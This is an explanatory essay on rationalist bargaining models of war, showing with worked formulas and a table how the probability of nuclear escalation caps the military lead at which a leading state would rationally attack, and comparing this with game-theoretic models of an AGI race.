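# Nuclear Escalation Risk and When a Leading State Would Start a Great-Power War

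## Why a stronger state might start a war, and what nuclear weapons change

Scholars have long debated whether a large gap in military strength makes war between great powers more likely. A much stronger state may see a reason to attack because it can expect to win, but its weaker rival may also see a reason to give way before any fighting starts. Nuclear weapons complicate both expectations, because a state that is losing a conventional war may still be able to destroy the winner's cities. The *leading state*, the one ahead in military technology, therefore has to weigh the danger of nuclear escalation when deciding whether to attack the *lagging state*, and how wide the gap would have to be for an attack to be worth that danger. The ratio r measures this gap by dividing the leading state's effective military capability by the lagging state's, so r = 2 means the leading state has twice the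 capability.

### The bargaining model of war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when they know beforehand that every side will lose lives and money. Two states that could foresee roughly how a war would end could agree to that outcome in advance and avoid those losses. Fearon therefore argues that an explanation of war between rational states has to show what stopped them from making a deal, not just that one side expected to gain from fighting.

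In Fearon's model, two states divide a prize worth 1, such as the territory between them. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize. The leading state wins with probability p, and the costs of fighting are c_A for the leading state and c_B for the lagging state. War is therefore worth p − c_A to the leading state and 1 − p − c_B to the lagging state. Let x be the leading state's share in a peaceful settlement. The leading state prefers the settlement if x is greater than p − c_A, and the lagging state prefers it if x is less than p + c_B. Both states prefer any division between those two values to war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two costs.

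If p = 0.7 and each side's costs are 0.1, war is worth 0.6 to the leading state, so it will accept nothing less. War is worth 0.2 to the lagging state, so it will concede up to 0.8. Both states would therefore accept any split that gives the leading state between 0.6 and 0.8. A split at 0.7 gives each side its expected share from war without the costs of fighting. The ends of the range work like the walk-away prices of a buyer and a seller, and *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car?* (Johnson 2026) teaches the model to military officers through the sale of a used car.

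The result rests on three fairly weak assumptions: victory has some true probability, whether or not the two governments know it; the prize is divisible; and leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake (Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception). The cost c is measured relative to the stakes, so a state with little to gain from winning has a high c even if it expects light damage.

A large gap in power changes the terms of peace but does not cause war by itself. Suppose a new technology raises the leading state's chance of victory from 0.7 to 0.9. The range moves up to between 0.8 and 1, and its width stays the same. The leading state can demand more, and the lagging state does better to concede than to fight because war is now worth nothing to it. If the lagging state still holds half the prize from an earlier period, the leading state would rather fight than leave things as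 they are. But a transfer of 0.3 or more would satisfy the leading state, so war follows only if something prevents the transfer.

*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) describes a long dispute over whether an even balance of power is safer than a preponderance. The statistical findings are mixed. Siverson and Tennefoss found more stability under an even balance, while Kim and Moul found more under a preponderance.

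The leading state's gain from victory, G, is therefore only what war would bring it beyond the best peaceful bargain it could get. The state has to weigh this gain, rather than the full value of victory, against the risk of nuclear retaliation.

### Why bargains fail

Bargaining can break down because the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the leading state puts its own chance of victory at 0.9 and the lagging state puts that chance at 0.5. If war costs each side 0.1, the leading state will accept no less than 0.8 and the lagging state will concede no more than 0.6, so no settlement satisfies both. Fearon argues that rational governments with the same facts should reach the same estimate, and that a disagreement like this must come from *private information*, facts that one side has and the other lacks.

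Governments have reasons to keep such facts private, or to lie about them. A state gets better terms by seeming stronger than it is, so its rivals discount what it tells them. A state that really is stronger may have to hide the reason, since an enemy who learns its plans can prepare for them. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan had good intelligence on Russian forces in Northeast Asia, while Russia knew little about the reformed Japanese army and refused to compromise, largely because its leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japanese leaders could not easily correct this mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made it harder to do so.

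The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* points out that a state with a secret technological lead may also be unable to use it on a small scale without letting its adversaries learn from it and respond.

It is less clear how much of these disagreements secrecy explains. If it were the main cause, leaders should lower their estimate of their own chances of winning when an opponent refuses to back down. Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way in a crisis, and he suggested that ordinary limits on human judgement may matter more.

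A *commitment problem* can cause war even when both sides agree on all the facts. Both can see a bargain they would prefer to fighting, but at least one of them would have a reason to break it later, and no authority above states can enforce it.

The most important case for a technological race is *preventive war*, which a state begins now because it expects to be weaker later. An example using round numbers in Fearon's model shows how it works. Suppose controlling the prize for one year is worth 1, and both states value each year at nine-tenths of the year before, so permanent control is worth 10. The leading state is ahead in research but has not yet turned it into weapons, and each side has a 0.5 probability of winning a war today. Next year the lagging state's probability will fall to 0.1 and stay there. Fighting a war reduces the lagging state's payoff by 1.

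- If the lagging state attacks now, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.
- If it waits, its rival can offer it at most the whole prize for this year, worth 1. From next year, war would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to the lagging state, so the leading state can demand everything and meet no resistance. Waiting is worth 1 in total.

The leading state would gladly promise to be generous next year to avoid fighting today, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it had grown stronger, so the lagging state attacks. This can happen even if the leading state isn't planning an invasion, because, as Fearon puts it, the lagging state fears the peace it will have to accept. He sees some of this in 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power and Russia had no believable way to promise restraint in the Balkans. He thinks this preventive motive made Germany more willing to run risks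 but did not cause the war by itself. The leading state can sometimes avoid the problem by giving away part of its new strength, as European powers did when they transferred territory as "compensation".

A *preemptive strike* is one that a state makes because it believes the other side is about to attack. The motive is the advantage of moving first, and the danger is immediate, whereas preventive war responds to a danger that may be years off. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the leading state wins with probability 0.85 if it strikes first and 0.55 if its rival does, and each side loses 0.1 of the value of what is in dispute by fighting. The leading state will hold its fire only if it gets a share of at least 0.75, and the lagging state will do so only if the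 leading state's share is no more than 0.65, so no division would keep both from attacking.

The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war disappears when the gap between a state's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if it strikes second is larger than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. Fearon doubts that leaders often face this situation, and notes that even in July 1914 they did not reason as though one side was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He expects first-strike advantages to raise the risk of war mainly by narrowing the range, which makes bargaining more likely to fail for other reasons.

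The last of Fearon's three causes is a stake that can't be divided. If one side must get the whole prize, the only possible settlements are 0 and 1, and neither lies in the range that both sides prefer to war, 0.6 to 0.8. The dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War, over which prince should take the Spanish throne, looks like an example. Fearon gives this cause less weight than the other two because states can usually link one dispute to another or pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska.

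### What nuclear weapons change

Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of the American military had so far been to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them" (quoted by Alagappa in *Exploring Roles, Strategies, and Implications*). The size of nuclear explosions was only part of his reason. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon follows Thomas Schelling in stressing that a state can deliver nuclear weapons onto an enemy's population without first defeating its army.

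This holds only if the weapons survive long enough for their owner to use them. *Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike, and states seek it by putting warheads on submarines, on mobile launchers and on bombers they can disperse. When two rivals both have it, either can destroy the other no matter who shoots first, which strategists call *mutual assured destruction*. To escape that condition, a state would need a *disarming strike*, an attack meant to destroy the rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. Strategists also call this a counterforce strike, and π is its chance of complete success.

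In the bargaining model, nuclear weapons raise the expected cost of war. Suppose p is still 0.7 and the lagging state's arsenal raises the leading state's expected cost from 0.1 to 0.6. War is then worth only 0.1 to the leading state, and the range of settlements both states prefer to war runs from 0.1 to 0.8. If the leading state's arsenal raises the lagging state's expected cost by the same amount, the lagging state would rather concede everything than fight, and the range runs from 0.1 to 1. If the leading state's expected cost exceeded 0.7, it would prefer even a settlement that gave it nothing to war. Expected cost is the damage multiplied by the chance of suffering it, so it depends heavily on how likely a conventional war is to turn nuclear.

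Greater losses from war also weaken the motive for preventive war. In the example with yearly payoffs, the lagging state attacked because fighting was worth 4 and waiting was worth 1. If its losses from war exceeded 4, which is two-fifths of the value of permanent control of the prize, it would prefer to wait. Nuclear retaliation could easily cause losses that large. But a government that expects to lose everything by waiting, including its independence, may still attack, because even terrible damage may look small by comparison.

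A disarming strike would undo much of this. If an attacker believed it could destroy the other side's arsenal, it would expect its own costs to fall back toward those of a conventional war, and the bargaining range would shrink again on the attacker's side.

Fearon (2025) uses North Korea as an example of how a nuclear arsenal protects a state. North Korea's population is less than half of South Korea's and 7 percent of the United States', and its economy is tiny compared with either of theirs. Before 1945, such a state would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Fearon argues that North Korea's arsenal now makes it quite secure against invasion, even though the United States has thousands more warheads, as long as some of North Korea's would survive an attack.

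But when both sides prefer almost any division to war, many bargains are acceptable, and the odds on the battlefield no longer determine which one they reach. Each side can try to get more by showing that it will tolerate more danger. Fearon says nuclear weapons turn great-power conflict from a wrestling match, which the stronger party tends to win, into an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. How much each side cares about the issue then matters at least as much as how strong it is. War remains possible, especially over places that both sides care about intensely, and he lists Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models a dispute of this kind, in which neither state would deliberately start a nuclear war over the prize but both may be willing to fight a conventional war that could become nuclear.

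### Races with and without an end

The leading state's choice also depends on whether the competition has a fixed end point. A *finite race* ends when one side reaches a known goal and takes the prize. In an *indefinite race*, which has no fixed end point, the states keep building and may attack in any period. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models an indefinite race in which two states choose each period how much to arm and whether to attack.

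Many recent models of competition over artificial intelligence (AI) describe finite races. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) consider a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and argue that the resulting danger of war should lead all states to prefer mutual restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much an endpoint can matter. In its model of a nuclear standoff, the more destructive a war would be, the more a state must stand to gain before it strikes first. In its model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, the severity of a disaster has no such effect, because holding back does not make disaster less likely. But the AGI model assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely and need not fear a second strike. In an indefinite race,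 no state reaches that position. The lagging state keeps its arsenal and may catch up, and the leading state can always delay an attack.

AI has revived the question because some writers expect it to produce larger and faster leads than earlier technologies did. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how AI that improves AI research could quickly carry one state far ahead, creating the sudden shift in power that drives preventive war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses the fear of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear-armed ones, and warns that rivals might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that AI could help an attacker find missiles and submarines.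 Fearon is unconvinced, arguing that a disarming strike would need thousands of untested steps to go right and that the defender could answer with decoys or hidden warheads. Miles Brundage, in the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, worries that a government might attack if it merely believed its deterrent was about to fail. He calls such an attack "preemptive", though it is preventive war in the sense defined above. Rendall and his co-authors also see some reasons for doubt, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and the two front-runners, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons.

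## The leading state's choice between war and peace, written as an inequality

Suppose the leading state has to decide once, today, whether to attack or to leave things as they are, and let peace be worth 0. If it attacks with conventional weapons, it wins with probability p and gains G, or it loses with probability 1 − p and suffers a loss L. It pays the cost of fighting, I, in both cases. There is also a probability q that the war turns nuclear and the lagging state's weapons do damage D to the attacker. On average, attacking pays if

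pG − (1 − p)L − I − qD > 0.

G is still only the gain from victory beyond the best peaceful bargain. L is the loss from defeat beyond the harm of the fighting itself, such as lost territory or the fall of the government. All the quantities are in the same unit, so if G is 1 and D is 20, the harm from retaliation would be twenty times the gain from victory. The attacker may suffer D even if it wins the conventional war.

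Solving for p gives the chance of victory that the leading state needs:

p > (L + I + qD) / (G + L).

If G = 1, L = 1, I = 0.1 and D = 20, the leading state needs a 55 percent chance of victory when there is no nuclear risk. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real pair of states. Each percentage point of q adds 0.2 to the expected loss from war, which raises the required chance of victory by 10 percentage points. The required chance is 85 percent at q = 3 percent, and at q = 4.5 percent even certain victory would only break even.

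Setting p to 1 gives the general form of this ceiling. Attack can be worthwhile only if q is less than (G − I)/D. The loss from defeat drops out because a state that is certain to win never suffers it. Conventional superiority can't raise the ceiling, because it helps the attacker only by raising p, and p cannot exceed 1. A leading state facing a higher q would have to make escalation less likely, reduce the damage it would suffer, or find more to gain before attack could be worthwhile.

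The inequality treats p and q as independent, which favours the attacker. A lagging state may become more willing to use nuclear weapons as it nears defeat, and in that case a larger lead would raise both p and q.

### How large a lead the leading state would need

To turn the required chance of victory into a technological gap, one needs a *contest success function*, a formula that turns relative capability into a chance of winning. The most common one depends on the ratio of the two sides' capabilities:

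p = r^k / (1 + r^k).

Evenly matched states (r = 1) each have a 50 percent chance of winning. The exponent k measures how decisive an advantage is. A state with twice its rival's capability wins 67 percent of the time if k = 1, 80 percent if k = 2 and 94 percent if k = 4. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) describes conflicts with a low exponent as "noisy". At k = 0 each side has an even chance regardless of strength, and as k approaches infinity the stronger side's chance of winning approaches 100 percent.

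Putting the two formulas together gives the required gap:

r > [(L + I + qD) / (G − I − qD)]^(1/k).

As q approaches its ceiling, the denominator approaches zero, so the required gap grows without limit. The table uses the same illustrative values as before.

| Escalation probability q | Required chance of victory | Required gap r if k = 1 | Required gap r if k = 2 | Required gap r if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
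| 0 | 55% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 1% | 65% | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2% | 75% | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3% | 85% | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 4% | 95% | 19 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 4.5% or more | no chance is high enough | none | none | none |

With k = 2, the first percentage point of nuclear risk raises the required gap from 1.1 to 1.4, while the fourth raises it from 2.4 to 4.4. A tenfold lead would justify attack at any q up to about 4.4 percent, and a hundredfold lead would raise that limit by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because extra strength adds less and less to the chance of victory of a state that is already ahead. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) shows that under the ratio formula, each addition to a side's forces can bring a larger gain than the last only while that side is weaker than its opponent. For k = 2, the gains stop growing at r = 0.58, where the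 chance of victory is 25 percent.

The exponent strongly affects the required gap but not the ceiling. If the stronger side always won, as in Frederick Lanchester's equations of combat, any lead would be enough when the nuclear risk was below 4.5 percent, and no lead would be enough above that. A higher L, the loss from defeat, also raises the required gap without moving the ceiling. If L were 5 instead of 1, the leading state would need r = 2.4 even with no nuclear risk, and r = 4.4 at q = 3 percent.

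The nuclear damage, D, matters more than either. Halving D to 10 doubles the ceiling to 9 percent and cuts the required gap at q = 4 percent from 4.4 to 1.7. If D is 100, the ceiling is 0.9 percent, and the leading state needs twice its rival's capability to attack at q = 0.5 percent. If a government thought the harm of losing several large cities was 500 times the benefit of winning a disputed territory, it would have to believe that the chance of escalation was below 1 in 550 before attacking. But a government that expected five times as much from victory (G = 5, with D back at 20) could accept a risk of up to 24.5 percent. When the fighting itself does little harm compared with the gain from victory, the ceiling is close to G/D, the ratio of that gain to the nuclear damage.

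### How well the formula fits real wars

Nobody knows the right value of k for a war between great powers. Jia and Skaperdas found only a small empirical literature on contest success functions, most of it based on two data sets. The more suitable one covers battles from 1600 to 1989, which usually lasted a day at most. Military historians scored each side's morale, leadership and other qualities knowing who had won, which may have biased their scores.

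Rotte and Schmidt used these data in 2002 to estimate what helped attackers win. Each one-unit increase in the ratio of the attacker's forces to the defender's was associated with a rise of about 5 percentage points in the attacker's chance of success. Better leadership was associated with a rise of 45 points and better morale with 27, while technology had no clear effect. At the data's average force ratio of roughly 2.2, the ratio formula with k = 2 would give a rise of about 13 points per unit. This suggests that numbers alone are less decisive than k = 2 implies, but it is weak evidence about r, which measures effective capability and so includes leadership and technology as well as numbers. Small advantages may also decide a long war more reliably than a day's battle, because they have time to add up.

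Defenders often have an advantage that the simple ratio leaves out. Jia and Skaperdas give a version of the formula that weights each side's strength separately. If the defender's weight is twice the attacker's and k = 2, the attacker needs a strength ratio about 1.4 times as large, so the 2.4 in the table becomes 3.4 and the 4.4 becomes 6.2.

Hirshleifer also proposes a rival formula, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' forces and not on their ratio:

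p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(M₁ − M₂))),

where M₁ and M₂ are the two sides' forces, and k again measures decisiveness but has a different scale. In one of his examples k is 0.04 and one side has 100 units. Its opponent would then need about 143 units for an 85 percent chance of victory. If the weaker side had 1,000 units, the stronger would need only 1,043, a lead of 4 percent. Under the ratio formula, doubling both sides' forces changes nothing. Under the difference formula it helps the stronger side, so a modest technological gap between two very large militaries could be enough for attack.

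Hirshleifer thinks the ratio formula suits near-ideal battles, with an open field, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness, while the difference formula suits wars in which the losing side has places to hide and the winner gets tired or distracted. The difference formula also allows the weaker side to give up without a fight, because a state that commits nothing still keeps a small share of the prize. Under the ratio formula, a state that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent that commits anything, so both sides always fight. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* analyses the difference version in full and identifies four possible outcomes: peace, submission, insurgency and war. Better weapons often move the two sides toward conflict and less often help to end it.

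The ceiling on q survives all of these changes, because no contest success function can give a probability above 1.

Even with the right formula, a government would have to estimate r before the war. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI makes this harder because nobody can count it as they count planes or missiles, and because a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack has already compromised its forces. Both sides could then believe they are likely to win. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the same uncertainty could mildly favour peace, because a state that can't tell whether an enemy has penetrated its systems should have less confidence in any complicated operation, including an attack. Which effect is stronger depends on whether governments recognise their own uncertainty.

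### Striking the nuclear weapons first

The leading state might instead begin with a disarming strike. This is a different gamble, because success removes the threat of retaliation and failure brings it on. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, includes a simple formula for it. The strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize V, which is the same thing as G above. It fails with probability 1 − π, and the attacker then suffers D. The attacker pays I either way, and waiting is worth 0. The attacker breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the prize has to be larger than

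V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

It is often more useful to fix the prize and ask how reliable the strike would have to be. Rearranging gives

π = (I + D) / (V + D).

With V = 1, I = 0.1 and D = 20, the strike needs a 95.7 percent chance of complete success. The required chance is 85 percent if D is 5 and 99.1 percent if D is 100. At D = 20, the attacker can tolerate a 4.3 percent chance of failure, slightly below the 4.5 percent ceiling on q for a conventional war that it is certain to win. The tolerance is lower because a failed strike in this model also loses the prize.

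Tan assumes that every failed strike brings the attacker the same loss, D. In practice, a strike might destroy all but a few warheads, and the attacker would then suffer less than D.

D matters less as π approaches 1, because each extra unit of damage raises the required prize by only (1 − π)/π. If the strike has an even chance of success, doubling D from 20 to 40 raises the required prize from about 20 to about 40. If the strike is 99 percent reliable, the same change raises it from 0.3 to 0.5. At π = 1, the required prize is just the cost of the operation. A lagging state that fears a disarming strike therefore gains little by making its warheads more destructive, and much more by making sure that some of them survive.

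When the required chance of success is this close to certainty, a government needs a very accurate estimate of its chances. At D = 20, a strike with a 97 percent chance of success is worth 0.27 on average, while one with a 93 percent chance is worth −0.57. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that even a very advanced AI could supply such an estimate, because so many steps would be untested. Simulations might help, but it would be hard to tell whether their forecasts were accurate. A cautious government would then have no sound basis for telling a strike worth making from a disastrous one, though an overconfident government might believe its simulations anyway.

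### Why a shared catastrophe may deter less than nuclear retaliation

Tan uses the nuclear case mainly as a contrast with the race to AGI. In the AGI race, the danger is that the first state to deploy AGI will lose control of it and harm everyone. A short calculation shows why the size of that danger does not affect each state's decision to move first.

Suppose two states can each deploy AGI. Let a be the chance that the system is safe, and let C be the damage to each state if it isn't. (Tan writes these as π and D; the new letters keep them apart from the nuclear quantities.) If the system is safe, the state that deployed it gets a share 1 − S of the prize V and the other state gets S. The two positions are worth:

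- deploying first: a(1 − S)V − (1 − a)C − I
- coming second: aSV − (1 − a)C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves a(1 − 2S)V − I. The catastrophe term cancels because a state suffers the catastrophe whether or not it moves first. Tan calls this the *cancellation effect*.

Suppose V = 1, a = 0.8, S = 0, I = 0.1 and C = 20. Deploying first is worth −3.3 and coming second −4, so each state prefers to be first by 0.7, even though both would be better off if nobody deployed. If C rises to 200, the values become −39.3 and −40, and the difference is still 0.7. Tan calls the range of prizes in which states race toward an expected loss the "suicide region". When C = 20, it runs from about 0.13 to 5.1, and it widens as C grows.

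In the nuclear case, the damage from retaliation counts only against attacking, because a state that doesn't attack avoids it if its rival only wants to deter. Retaliation therefore works as a penalty for attacking, and one of Tan's proposed remedies for the AGI race would create a similar penalty for deploying a system without a safety certificate. A regulator would make a state post collateral before deployment and forfeit it if the system wasn't certified. If the winner takes everything, adding this private cost to the model gives a threshold for deployment with the same form as V*.

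C cancels out for every value of S, but the incentive to deploy first depends on how the states divide the prize. In the example, a second-place share of 44 percent is enough to remove the advantage of going first, and an even split removes it whatever the prize is worth. Tan assumes that the winner completely dominates its rival, which puts S close to 0. But Fearon argues that a state whose nuclear weapons would survive an attack could still protect its vital interests without its own AGI, which would put S well above 0.

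Tan also assumes that if a state waits, its rival will deploy instead. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lets both states choose. Each can develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less on safety. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A state that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. Both states lose c if either accelerates.

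If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating improves a state's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs it c. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, in the sense that neither state gains by abandoning it alone, when

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, so the right-hand side is 2.4. If c = 4, each state gets 6 from mutual restraint and 4.4 from breaking it. But if the rival accelerates, a state gets 2 by also accelerating and −0.4 by holding back. Once the rival accelerates, c is subtracted from both of the state's options, so it cancels, just as the catastrophe does in Tan's model.

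The two results are therefore compatible. A shared catastrophe can deter a state only if that state expects its rival to hold back. Tan replies to Abraham and colleagues that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. The distinction is fair, but it makes his conclusion depend on whether states can still stop and verify that their rivals have stopped too, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification. Their result also assumes that both governments agree on the size of the risk. When they extend the model to many rounds, restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime.

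*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further, finding that a state may do better to pause even when its rival races. The paper assumes that a racing state has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while a pausing state would win safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, its formulas imply that mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.6 times the value of the prize. Above about 8.9 times, each state would pause whatever the other did. The shared harm no longer cancels out of the comparison because a state that pauses while its rival races still wins about 18 percent of the time, and each of those wins prevents a possible catastrophe. The assumption that a pausing state can still win is generous, since a state that had really stopped work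 would not win at all.

Other work on the same race is similarly divided. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that in a single round the United States and China would each sabotage the other, and that the option of a preemptive strike makes matters worse. But cooperation becomes possible when he adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries.

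Because of the cancellation effect, nuclear weapons deter an attack only to the extent that attacking makes their use more likely. The attack inequality sets the value of peace at 0, so it assumes a state that doesn't attack faces no nuclear danger. If the leading state believed it had a 3 percent chance of suffering a nuclear attack by waiting and a 4 percent chance by going to war, only the extra percentage point would count against war. In the example with k = 2, the required gap would fall from 4.4 to 1.4.

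### What expected value leaves out

The attack inequality, like both of Tan's calculations, assumes that states are *risk-neutral*, meaning that they care only about the average outcome. A risk-neutral government would treat a 4 percent chance of losing 20 as equal to a certain loss of 0.8. Most governments would probably fear the first more. If a government gave the nuclear loss twice its ordinary weight, the ceiling on q would fall from 4.5 to 2.25 percent. A leader who saw little difference between losing a few cities and losing many might give it a quarter of its ordinary weight, and the ceiling would rise to 18 percent. Fearon notes in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that strategists have argued since the start of the nuclear age about how much to fear leaders who welcome large risks.

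The inequality also treats the state as a single decision-maker, while the people who choose war may have their own interests. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model and point to the four-year American presidential cycle, which can reward short-term decisions that are bad for the country. Suppose a victory worth 1 to the country is worth 2 to its leader because it would keep him in office. If he values the nuclear loss at the same 20 as everyone else, his personal ceiling is 9.5 percent rather than 4.5. A leader who expected to survive in a bunker might also assign a lower D. Private stakes can also discourage war, because a leader who would lose power or his life after a defeat has a higher L and needs a larger lead before he attacks.

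The lagging state's leader has private stakes too. Fearon suggests that Kim Jong Un may care more about keeping power than any of his adversaries care about removing him, and might be willing to launch missiles if he thought he was losing it. A war to overthrow a government could therefore have a much higher q than a war over a border, even with the same military balance.

The table also holds G fixed as the lead grows, but in the bargaining model a stronger state can demand more without fighting, and G shrinks by whatever the lagging state concedes. If threats alone would win the leading state half of a prize worth 1, G is only 0.5 and the ceiling on q falls to 2 percent. If threats would win it nine-tenths, G is 0.1, which only covers the cost of fighting, so the state would not gain by attacking even with no nuclear risk. A growing lead may therefore raise the leading state's chance of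 victory while reducing what it would gain from war.

How much this matters depends on whether the lagging state would give way, and a nuclear-armed state may not. Fearon points out that American superiority in nuclear and conventional forces has given the United States no noticeable ability to make North Korea stop developing nuclear weapons. Threats achieve little against a rival like that, so G stays large, and the leading state still has to weigh it against qD.

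## How likely a conventional war between nuclear states is to turn nuclear

In the worked example, no lead could justify an attack once the escalation probability, q, reached 4.5 percent. Whether q would reach a figure like that depends on how a conventional war could become nuclear. A government might use nuclear weapons because it was losing. The two sides might also lose control of the fighting, or conventional attacks might damage a state's nuclear forces so badly that it feared losing them.

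### Nuclear use by a losing state

A government has little reason to use nuclear weapons in a conventional war it is winning, but if it is losing, it may see a nuclear strike as its only chance of a better outcome. Strategists call such a strike *gambling for resurrection*. It would probably be limited, perhaps to an invasion fleet or an air base, because the aim would be to frighten the enemy into stopping.

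Suppose defeat would cost the losing government B and nuclear devastation would cost it N. A limited strike has a chance s of bringing a settlement the government can live with, worth 0. If the strike fails, the war escalates and the government suffers N. The strike is better than accepting defeat when (1 − s)N < B, which means

s > 1 − B/N.

If devastation would be ten times as bad as defeat, the strike needs more than a 90 percent chance of working. But if the leaders think losing power would be 80 percent as bad as devastation, a chance just above 20 percent is enough.

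B is much larger in a war to overthrow a government than in one over a border, and the rival may see a war as a fight for survival even if the leading state considers it limited. The leading state can therefore lower q by asking for less, but it then has less to gain. *Threading the Needle* (2025) describes a similar "power-risk tradeoff", in which actions that put more pressure on a nuclear-armed opponent also raise the risk of escalation. It argues that threats of limited conventional success can still work if, among other conditions, the state making the threats can reach its objective without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect.

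### Threats that leave something to chance

If two states can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, a deliberate attack by one on the other's cities over a limited prize would be close to suicide, so a threat to launch one is hard to believe. Schelling argued that a state can instead take steps that create some risk of a nuclear war neither side wants, such as moving troops forward or putting its forces on alert. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance" and compared it to rocking a boat with both rivals in it. Such contests are called *brinkmanship*.

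Suppose a disputed territory is worth 1 to the leading state and 2 to the lagging state, and nuclear war would be a loss of 20 for each. A state that gives way gets nothing, while one that holds on faces a probability x of nuclear war and otherwise gets the territory when its rival gives way. Holding on is worthwhile for the leading state if (1 − x) × 1 is greater than 20x, so it will accept a risk of up to 4.8 percent. The lagging state will accept up to 9.1 percent. If both knew these limits, the leading state would give way at once. The danger arises when they don't know the limits, because each may then keep raising the risk in the hope that the other is about to stop.

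States can raise the risk of nuclear war by fighting a conventional one. Schelling thought a main consequence of limited war, and possibly a main purpose of fighting one, was "to raise the risk of larger war" (quoted in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*).

Military strength plays almost no part in this account. Powell (2015) tries to include it in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*. In his model, a challenger that uses more force is more likely to win on the battlefield, but it also increases the potential risk of nuclear war. The model's challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the side that cares more about the dispute. A leading state challenging such a defender would fight with less than its full strength, so its advantage in the war would be smaller than its technological lead suggests.

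### Conventional attacks that threaten nuclear forces

The political scientist Barry Posen described how a conventional war could turn nuclear without either side intending it. Modern militaries try to win conventional wars partly by destroying radars, communications and command posts. Some of these may also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, and some missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. As the attacks continue, the lagging state may find that it can no longer detect incoming missiles or communicate with its launch crews. It can't easily tell whether this is a side effect of the conventional campaign or the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces. It may then give local commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons, or use them while it still can.

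A technological lead could make this more likely because it lets the leading state hit more of these targets in less time. The leading state could also attack the nuclear forces on purpose, but that is a separate decision with its own chance of success, π.

War also makes ordinary accidents more dangerous. Officers who expect an attack are more likely to believe a false alarm, and forces that go to the wrong place because of a misread map or a faulty navigation system can make a small operation look like a large one.

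### How the length of a war affects the risk

All these accidents and misunderstandings have more time to happen in a long war than in a short one. The political scientist Peter Schram builds *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* around this point. His model has two nuclear-armed states, a defender that holds an asset and a challenger that wants it, and they make three choices in order:

1. The defender chooses its conventional forces, which set its chance p of winning a war. Stronger forces cost more.
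2. The challenger decides whether to challenge.
3. If it does, the defender gives up the asset or fights.

Neither state can start a nuclear war on purpose. Once fighting begins, it ends in a conventional victory for one side or in an unintended nuclear exchange. The rate at which wars end in a nuclear exchange is n, which is higher if the two states have accident-prone command systems or fight near nuclear sites. The rate at which they end conventionally is α/(p(1 − p)), where α sets the general pace of the war. This rate is lowest when the two sides are evenly matched and rises steeply as the war becomes one-sided. The chance that the war turns nuclear is therefore

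q = np(1 − p) / (α + np(1 − p)).

The formula gives the same q whether p is the defender's chance of winning or the challenger's. With α = 1 and n = 0.2, q is 4.8 percent for evenly matched states. It falls to 3.1 percent if one side has an 80 percent chance of winning and to 0.2 percent if that chance is 99 percent.

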